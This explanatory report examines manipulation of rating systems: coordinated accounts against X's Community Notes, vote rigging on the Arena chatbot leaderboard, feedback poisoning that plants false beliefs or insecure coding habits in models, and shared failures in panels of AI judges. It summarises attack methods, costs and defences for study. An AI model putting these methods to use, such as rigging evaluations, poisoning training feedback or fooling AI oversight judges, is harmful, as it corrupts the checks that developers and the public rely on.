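During the 2024 British general election, five accounts worked together to protect 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected with the Conservative Party, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The accounts marked down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election. An unusually high share of the notes the group opposed lost their "helpful" status.

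Indicator suggests this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It does not know who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were reasonable. The overlap also does not show that five accounts decided the outcome, because other Conservative supporters probably disliked the same notes. But a few ratings can push a note that has only just reached 0.40 back below it, so five accounts could plausibly have done this to notes that were already unpopular with one side.

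The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered similar risks when it advised Meta on where to introduce community notes. It observed that such a system assumes a diverse and independent group will judge posts in good faith, and that this assumption may fail where someone has repeatedly shown they can coordinate large numbers of accounts. It advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of such coordinated networks.

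### How much depends on a few raters

Small groups matter more when few people do most of the rating and writing. Nudo and colleagues examined all 184 million ratings up to December 2025 and found that 20% of raters had given about 80% of them. According to Indicator, the top 1% of note writers in 2024 wrote almost a third of the notes that raters found helpful.

To test how much the results depended on the most active raters, Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of the top ten, who make up 0.0008% of all raters, and ran X's software again. Of 152,565 visible notes, 4,587 (3.0%) no longer qualified. (The paper prints percentages that are a hundred times too small.) Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. The largest test removed 10,000 people, less than 0.8% of raters.

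The rerun shows that thousands of notes had so little support to spare that losing ten people's ratings was enough to hide them. An attacker who wanted those notes hidden would not have needed many ratings either. This doesn't mean that the ten were manipulating the system, and they may have been its most diligent volunteers. Without them, others might have rated the same notes. The rerun also reopened old notes whose status X would normally have locked.

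The busiest raters were also more partisan than the rest. Nudo and colleagues estimated raters' political leanings from a subset of ratings on posts by people with a known party. The left-leaning and right-leaning groups overlapped considerably among the least active tenth of raters, but stood much further apart among the most active tenth. Busy raters also kept returning to posts by the same people. Agreement between the two camps therefore depends most on the volunteers who are least likely to reach it.

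### Disagreement without an attack

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, a rumour spread on X that an update of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press had published the update in two parts, a minute apart, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. County records showed that Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two parts, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration also called the claim false.

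Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online rumours, collected the notes that volunteers and AI systems had written about a false claim concerning the Los Angeles mayoral election. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) counted 60 notes on 29 posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Although 51 of the notes correctly said the claim was false, X displayed none of the 60. Nearly all of them had plenty of ratings, but raters from the two camps did not agree about them.

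DiResta reports no coordinated voting, and none was necessary. If enough people on one side want to believe a claim, or distrust everyone who denies it, their sincere ratings block the correction. An attacker who only wants such a claim to stay uncorrected doesn't need to manipulate any ratings, and may only need to pick claims that one party will defend.

The pattern is not peculiar to Los Angeles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

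| Election | Election notes that X displayed | All notes that X displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of the notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which no political party defends. It displayed notes least often on posts by prominent partisans. Among posts for which users had written notes, X showed a note on 3% of those by Elon Musk, its owner, and on less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

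The percentages don't rule out the possibility that election notes are worse than other notes. De la Fuente and colleagues themselves checked the 25 proposed notes with the most ratings. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had displayed only two of those. The sample is small, but it suggests that many good notes go undisplayed along with the bad ones.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes leaves polarizing posts under-corrected by design. Requiring agreement across camps is sensible, because a simple majority would let whichever camp had more volunteers attach its own opinions to the other's posts. People across the political spectrum also seem to trust Community Notes, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect it might lose some of that trust if it intervened more often in heated disputes. But a missing note is easy to misread, because it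 can mean that the post is accurate, that too few people rated the correction, or that half the raters were never going to accept it.

### Comparing volunteers with invited raters

X has added a safeguard against imitated disagreement called population sample filtering. Both attacks depend on raters being able to choose which notes they rate. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed headed "Needs Your Help". The filter calculates a second score from these invited ratings alone. If it differs from the note's usual score by more than a set amount, X does not display the note.

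Suppose X invited a random 1% of eligible raters to judge each note, so that chance rather than interest decided who judged it. Only about one in a hundred of the attacker's accounts would be invited, so the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample. By Selvam and colleagues' formula, this would raise the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. Everyone could still rate freely, and X would not have to raise the threshold for honest notes.

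The hundredfold increase comes from the cost model, not from measurements of the filter's performance. It also depends on who answers the invitations. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of eligible accounts and answers every invitation, while only one honest person in twenty responds. The attacker then supplies about 17% of the invited ratings, or about 17 times its share of accounts. Controlling 1% would still be expensive, requiring roughly 13,000 accounts and $39,000 a month for phone numbers.

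The filter also cannot restore a good note that hostile raters have already pushed below the threshold, because it can only keep notes from appearing. In the Los Angeles case, asking more people would probably have produced more of the same disagreement. A platform could also use invited ratings to restore a note if the invited raters liked it much more than the volunteers did. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for sudden falls in the share of one side's notes that get published. They add that the software's estimates of a note's leaning may be too inaccurate for this, so the platform would need an outside way to classify notes.

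Four of the seven people who wrote *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes for xAI, the company that owns X, and the lead author had been an intern on the team. They had little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in their own product, so their evidence for it is fairly persuasive. Their account of the remedy, a filter, deserves more caution, particularly because X was already using it before the paper came out. X has published the filter's code, so outsiders can test at least part of the claim.

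### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X opened Community Notes to AI systems that write notes. People still rate the notes, and those written by AI must pass the same test as any other. In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of displayed notes over the seven months to March 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that by September 2026 a single AI system, X's own Community Writer, was producing 52% of displayed notes.

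AI notes do well with raters. R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. These figures somewhat overstate the AI advantage, because about 18% of human notes argue that a post needs no correction. X does not intend those notes for public display, and its interface lets AI systems write only corrections. Without them, the human rate would be closer to 11%. The AI advantage also holds for political notes, at 15.8% to 5.7%, perhaps because AI notes cite more sources and raters less often find them argumentative. When raters reject an AI note, the most common reason is that the post did not need one, for instance because it was a joke.

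More notes help only if people rate them. Volunteers' attention was already scarce, and each extra note competes for it, which could leave each note with fewer honest ratings for an attacker to outweigh. So far, AI notes seem to have used that attention fairly well. R Street Institute calculated that raters gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one, though notes not meant for display inflate the human figure.

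The change also concentrates power over which posts get a correction. Indicator reported in 2026 that eight bots were writing half of the notes, and described the people behind such bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, X itself was running the six AI writers that dominated the programme, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Raters can reject bad notes from any of these systems, but only once the notes are written, so someone who could influence which posts the Community Writer ignores would not need to defeat the bridging rule. Human volunteers remain a partial backstop, and Miller and colleagues report that 30% of posts with notes have only human-written ones. Users' requests also help determine which posts the AI systems see.

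Better-written notes have not ended the deadlock over partisan claims. AI systems wrote 13 of the Los Angeles notes, and X's own tool for drafting notes at first confirmed the misleading screenshot before it corrected itself. DiResta later built an AI note writer for election rumours. It uses several models to check one another's drafts, and she still approves each note herself. Reliable sources were hard to find because many government websites block automated visitors, and an accurate, neutrally worded note could still stall because raters from the two camps did not agree on it.

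## Rater pools that rank and train AI models

AI companies and researchers use millions of comparisons between chatbot answers to rank existing models and train new ones. Unlike Community Notes raters, who can check a note against its sources, the people who compare two answers often have nothing to check, because they are only asked which one they prefer.

### How votes on pairs become a ranking

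Chatbot Arena, now simply called Arena, counts a vote only if the visitor casts it before the site reveals the two models' names. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site combines the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each language model gets a single score, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

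The software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 votes, the formula puts A about 70 points ahead. Twenty more votes for B would reduce the lead to zero, as in any majority vote with a margin of 20.

With three or more models, votes on one pair affect the rating gaps between other pairs. Suppose A and B have never met, but each has beaten a third model, C, in 60 votes out of 100. A and B are then tied, each 70 points ahead of C. If ten more people prefer C to B, B's lead over C falls to 32 points, and A moves 39 points ahead of B without any new votes on A.

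Arena needs these links because its roughly 300 models form almost 45,000 pairs, too many to collect plenty of votes on each. But according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the links also bring in an old weakness. Earlier research had shown that the Bradley-Terry method in effect ranks candidates by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter places below it. Under that rule, supporters of candidate A can hurt a rival, B, by ranking weak candidates above B. They can also nominate extra candidates who usually beat B but lose to A. Political scientists have documented both tactics in Kiribati, a Pacific nation that uses the Borda count in some elections.

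### How the same votes train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and the developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score *r*. The usual assumption is again Bradley-Terry, written here with a different scale:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model also scores answers nobody has rated, a rater's choices affect many more answers than the ones that rater saw. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly, using either pairs of answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO) or single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Kahneman-Tversky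 optimization, or KTO).

Using raters to rank models overlaps with using them to train models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that when developers test unreleased models on the site, it shares conversations with them to help them improve those models.

### Who would pay for a verdict

The obvious attacker on a leaderboard is a developer who wants a higher rank, because rankings influence which models people use and which companies investors fund. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year from detailed evaluations it sells to AI companies and other businesses. Researchers also use Arena's ranking to check automated tests of chatbots, so an error in the ranking can spread to the tests.

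An attacker who targets training data wants a model to hold a certain belief or behave in a certain way, for instance to repeat a false story about a company. Whether the target is training data or a model's ranking, the attacker's whole gain comes from the verdict, and few honest raters would notice that a particular model or belief needed defending.

### How many votes move a model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, replayed 1.7 million real Chatbot Arena votes offline and added hostile ones, assuming that the site had no defences. Among the top five models, moving up one place took between 322 and 1,236 hostile votes, and moving from fifth to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. One rose from 129th to 125th with 381 hostile votes.

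These figures include only votes on the attacker's chosen model, which appears in one or two of every hundred matchups. The attacker has to keep asking questions until that model appears, so moving it from fifth place to first took about 206,000 questions.

An attacker can waste fewer questions by voting in every matchup, not only those that include the chosen model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 added votes, voting only in the chosen model's matchups raised it by about four places on average, while also voting in the other matchups to help it raised it by about ten. Even when the chosen model never appeared in a new matchup, it rose five or six places.

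Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. That is plausible where two neighbouring models are nearly tied, but their main result works out at about 2,000 votes per place gained. They count every question as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the 206,000 questions in the earlier study, not the 3,127 votes. Even this comparison is loose, because their models mostly started far below the top five. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by about one place at most. Those voters were judging whatever pair the site showed them, not opposing the attack, and most of their votes had little to do with the model in question.

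Rankings move more when the data set is smaller. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used 55,000 votes, and Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000.

| Study | Votes in the data | Hostile votes | Effect on the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 322 to 1,236, from 18,000 to 60,000 questions | up one place within the top five |
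| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | up about ten places on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | 55,000 | 10% | up four, seven and at least nine places for three models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | up to 10,000 | up as many as 20 places |

Fleisig and colleagues found that moving a model up two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move up. The number of votes needed grew roughly in line with the size of the leaderboard, much as voting theory predicts for an electorate that leans one way. Arena's leaderboards for code and search have about as many votes as the study's dataset. The main text leaderboard has more than five million, so the same 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

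### Honest votes on chosen questions

An attacker can raise a model's rank on Arena with honest votes. Models have different strengths, and visitors choose their own questions, so the attacker can ask about the model's best subject and vote sincerely for the better answer. In a simulation by Fleisig and colleagues, adding votes on Hungarian questions moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and adding votes on Croatian questions moved another from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 such votes could change a model's rank.

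The researchers also added ten copies of an unrelated model, chosen because it took more votes from the target's rivals than from the target. This raised some models by up to 15 places, though most gained between one and seven. Combining the copies with favourable questions raised one model by 45 places. Checks on individual voters would not detect this, because a developer adds the extra models and every vote can reflect the voter's real opinion.

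### Why anonymity protects less than it seems

Hiding the models' names keeps honest visitors from voting for a favourite brand, but it works less well against someone who has studied the models. Language models have recognisable patterns of wording, and the visitor chooses the question. Huang and colleagues identified a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested, using little more than word counts. A developer can identify its own model most easily, because it can compare an answer with the model's records or train the model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text.

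Arena discards votes when an answer reveals a model's name, but the subtler clues remain. The timing of tests can also help an attacker. The site tells developers when it begins testing their models and under which aliases, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this may make manipulation easier. In one of their tests, Zhao and colleagues noticed that 20% of the answers came from a family of models released two days later, presumably because the site was showing new models more often.

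### Arena's defences

Huang and colleagues reported their attack to the site in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, which is mildly reassuring, although a careful attempt would be hard to detect. The site already had bot detection, limits on how often a visitor could vote and a check for unusual voting patterns, and it was adding logins. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated queries past the bot detection and submitted votes, choosing "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results.

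Huang and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to the attacker's bill. If the attack takes *N* actions, each account can safely perform *m* of them, an account costs *a* and an action costs *c*, the total is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil a + N c + D$$

where *D* is the one-time cost of learning to recognise the chosen model, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without defences almost the whole bill is *D*, which they put at $440. Logins raise *a* and voting limits lower *m*. If the site ignored repeated questions, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20. The 206,000 questions needed to go from fifth place to first would then cost about $450,000. That would stop a prankster but perhaps not a large AI company, and a company that can recognise its own model wouldn't have to pay most of it.

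The site can also look for voters who disagree too often with everyone else, which catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the chosen model is absent. This fails if the attacker follows the public ranking in those matchups, because most of the votes then look normal. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would expose the copying but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model that the existing scores clearly predicted would lose. Even the strictest version left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places instead of nine or ten, and such a filter also discards honest votes for unexpected winners.

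Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to different kinds of question, so that adding many Hungarian ones would have less effect. They also tested a version of the ranking that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this version, the largest gain from adding copies of a model fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

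*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the top three models on Arena's text leaderboard had scores of 1507, 1505 and 1504 in early September 2026. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-point lead means the first model should beat the second 50.3% of the time. The leader had 27,189 votes. If it had won roughly half of its matchups, about 160 extra defeats would have erased its lead.

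An attack of that size would change little for a careful reader, because the leader's score had a five-point margin of error and scores within that margin count as tied. But a developer may care only about advertising, where "first place" works better than "tied with several others". Close rankings are also fragile without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing as few as three votes in 100,000 could change the top of a leaderboard.

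People also argue about Arena's own rules, which let developers test several private versions of a model and release the best one. This can inflate the winner's score by luck. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. Eleven points would have covered most of the gap between first and eighth place in September. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. It has also published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations but not who cast the votes.

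### Careless, hostile and sincerely divided raters

Hostile votes do more damage than random ones. In the earlier example, where models A and B split the vote 60 to 40, if 10% of voters click at random, A's expected share falls to 59% and its rating lead drops from 70 points to 63. If that 10% always vote for B instead, A's share falls to 54% and its lead to 28 points. Random clicking only moves the expected result towards a tie, but hostile votes put B ahead once they exceed one sixth of the total.

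Random votes can still change the order of a crowded leaderboard. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of their 55,000 votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved by five places, one up and one down. All three had relatively few votes, so chance mattered more. The same share of hostile votes moved all three up, and further than the random votes did.

A third group of raters disagrees in good faith. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and as much time as they wanted, but their agreement was little better than chance on most measures.

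| Raters | What their votes look like | Checks that help | What the checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Random, with no favourite | Comparing each rater's overall ranking of the models with other people's; asking for written reasons | Raters with only a few votes |
| Hostile | Repeatedly helpful to one model | Looking for accounts whose votes nearly always help the same model; login and voting limits | Attackers who mix in ordinary votes or use many accounts |
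| Sincerely divided | Different from one another on open-ended questions | None needed, though a ranking could give more weight to questions that separate the models | – |

A platform that deletes votes only because they disagree with the majority will remove many from the third group. It may also miss a hostile voter, who can ask open-ended questions on which any vote looks reasonable. Attention checks, which ask for an obviously correct response, catch people who aren't reading, but a hostile rater reads carefully and will pass them.

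### Teaching a model a false belief

Users who rate a chatbot's answers can't write those answers, and one person's ratings are a tiny part of the total. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether these limits are enough to stop an attacker from influencing training through the feedback buttons. Their simulated attacker asked questions that sometimes made the model produce a false statement, and gave that answer a thumbs-up each time.

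The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile. One aim was to make it treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only such tests would not have noticed the attack.

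The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with fake financial news, a model trained on 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false claim 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. As in a vote, only people who take part in the case at hand count, and perhaps no honest person has rated answers about an obscure claim.

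However, multiple-choice questions exaggerate the danger. When Hillel and colleagues asked the model an open question, what a wag is, it still usually gave its original answer after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The attack was also weaker with DPO than with KTO. With DPO, the model made the false claim on about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones.

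Insecure programming was easier to teach. After training with 10% hostile ratings, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing something it knows. A developer is probably also less likely to notice a subtle bad habit than a made-up animal.

These experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Companies may also filter feedback before they train on it, and an outsider can't tell whether a given rating will reach a model. The experiments therefore don't show how often an attack on a current commercial chatbot would succeed, but they do show that having many honest users is a poor defence by itself. To catch an attack, a company would have to look for many ratings that support one narrow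 claim, and compare that claim with an outside source before training. Checking for careless raters wouldn't help, because the attackers rate consistently.

### Removing the reward for exaggeration

Raters with real preferences may also misreport them to gain influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models training in which each rater wants the chatbot to suit their own taste and the developer wants the highest average satisfaction. The paper proves that a single rater who misreports can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

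A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, or 10% with ten labellers. The proof relies on the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller can leave the others with nothing they want, and the two fixed options may both be bad.

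They therefore propose a compromise based on medians. Suppose five labellers want answers of 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 words. The average and the median are both 400. If the last labeller claims to want 2,600 words, the average doubles to 800 but the median stays at 400. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and makes cautious assumptions where the data are inconclusive.

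The labeller can still gain a little from misreporting, because the estimates are uncertain. This gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit on it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in average satisfaction is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and *κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best possible behaviour. The first term falls as more labellers take part, but the second rises. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term where it was, which means eight times as many in all.

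These guarantees also assume that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is optimistic for a language model because features such as length and thoroughness tend to go together. A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three of five labellers slightly prefer jokes and two find them very offensive, the median favours jokes.

The method would do little against the false belief about wags. It assumes that the developer chooses which answers each labeller compares, but the attacker in that experiment chose the questions. If nobody else has rated an answer about wags, the median opinion is the attacker's. Even on subjects that many people rate, an attacker can control the median by using fake accounts to make up more than half of the labellers. A developer who uses medians therefore has to put the same questions to several people and know that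 they are separate people.

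## When many participants are not independent

Even when raters are separate people, each extra vote may add little. People or models that learned from the same sources tend to make the same mistakes, and judges who can see earlier votes may copy them. Sometimes a single actor controls most of the accounts. The number of votes then overstates how much checking was done, and an attacker has to get past far fewer independent judgements than there are votes.

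### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. The usual formula comes from survey research. Ten neighbours tell a pollster less about a country than ten people from across it, and the statistician Leslie Kish worked out how to correct for this in the 1960s.

Suppose *n* judges assess the same cases, each judge's errors have variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes are no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that both always fail on the same cases. The variance of the judges' average error is

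$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent judges would have a variance of *σ*² divided by their number. The number of independent judges that would do equally well is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Nine judges with *r* = 0.4 count as 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1, independent judges. As more judges join, this number approaches 1/*r*, so no number of such judges counts as more than 2.5.

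| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In the earlier example where the evidence misleads voters in a quarter of cases, *r* is 0.125, so a million voters count as at most eight. Eight independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would reach the correct verdict in about 71% of cases if a coin toss settled ties, whereas the majority of the million voters is right in 75%.

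### AI juries

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. But a single AI judge has biases, such as favouring answers from related models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different developers' model families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge and showed less of this favouritism. It also cost less than a seventh as much.

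Such a jury helps only to the extent that its members fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, about 60% of the time on one set of questions. Related models agreed most, but a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no publicly stated link between them explains it. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing a panel's members with more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share they have in common.

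Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected between accurate models. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A panel of similar judges can therefore favor the same models as well as miss the same errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independence a panel loses. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items in each of four tasks. In two of the tasks, the models said whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third they chose the likelier of two explanations, and in the fourth the better of two chatbot answers. The correct answer in the first three tasks was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli also simulated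 nine judges, each with the same error pattern as one of the models at each of three levels of difficulty, whose mistakes were otherwise independent.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
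| Better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set of sentence pairs, the panel was less accurate than independent judges would have been because its members made mistakes on the same items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In half of these cases, the judges saw a contradiction where most people saw none. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, an error rate of 9.1%. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when unanimous.

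A person could review every item on which the judges disagree, but in this set that would mean checking 681 of the 1,000 items, and it would still miss the 29 that the judges unanimously got wrong.

Obvious ways to make the panel more independent did little. Judges from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different ones, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. Removing a judge improved the majority's accuracy in six of nine cases. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped, and the best stable weighting method closed only 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

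Some of the "mistakes" in these tests are debatable, because people disagree on many of the items. But the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three tasks with human labels. People evidently share mistakes too, but apparently fewer than these models do.

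### Do larger or better-chosen panels help?

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same kinds of sentence and explanation tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The 32 models reproduced the way people split on an item (for instance, 60% for one answer, 30% for another and 10% for the third) about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did. Li and colleagues project that 32 judges already achieve at least 94% of what an unlimited number of similar judges could.

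Choosing members for their differences helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, and the judges they replaced were in the top six. Even so, the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and a measure of panel diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The strong judges who left had mostly duplicated what the remaining judges contributed.

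A panel beats its best member on some tasks but not on others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

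*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found the opposite. Its panel of 21 judges, made by combining several models with several sets of instructions, was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family contributed more than rewording the instructions for an existing one.

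These results are compatible with the original case for AI juries. A panel can easily beat a typical judge, because individual quirks partly cancel, and still do worse than its best member. Developers often can't tell which judge is best without a set of correct answers to test them on. A panel is therefore a sensible precaution against picking a bad judge, but a large panel gives little reassurance about mistakes the judges share.

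### Why one shared weakness is enough

Suppose a misleading document has a 30% chance of fooling each of nine judges. If the judges fail independently, it fools a majority only about 10% of the time, and with 101 judges it practically never does. If they all fall for the same documents, it fools the majority 30% of the time however many judges there are. An attacker therefore needs only one trick to work when the judges share a weakness, but several different tricks to work at once when they are independent.

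The average correlation can also look reassuring when the weakness is rare. Suppose that in 99% of cases, nine judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. The remaining 1% all contain the same kind of forged quotation, and every judge gets them wrong, so an attacker who discovers the forged quotation wins every time. The panel's majority is still right 98.9% of the time overall. The average correlation is only 0.08, so the formula gives 5.4 effective votes, more than twice as many as Kohli found in any of the four tasks.

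The effective number of votes therefore describes how a panel performs on the cases in the test. It is useful for deciding whether a tenth judge is worth paying for. To learn how secure the panel is, a developer would have to search, as an attacker would, for inputs on which the judges fail together. The search may not take long if the judges are public models that anyone can query privately.

If a forgery fools nine judges, adding an independent tenth who recognises it does not change the verdict under majority rule, because the vote only goes from 9–0 to 9–1. The tenth judge's knowledge can affect the outcome only if a single objection can stop the decision or send it for review, and such a rule makes it easier to block honest results.

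### When judges copy one another

Judges with different knowledge can still cast the same vote if they see how others voted. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can happen among sensible people. Suppose people vote one after another on a yes-or-no question, and each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and can see all the earlier votes. If one answer is two votes ahead, the next person's own evidence is too weak to outweigh that lead, so that person votes for the leading answer. Everyone afterwards is in the same position and does so too.

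If people follow their own evidence whenever the record leaves the matter evenly balanced, the wrong answer gets two votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.31$$

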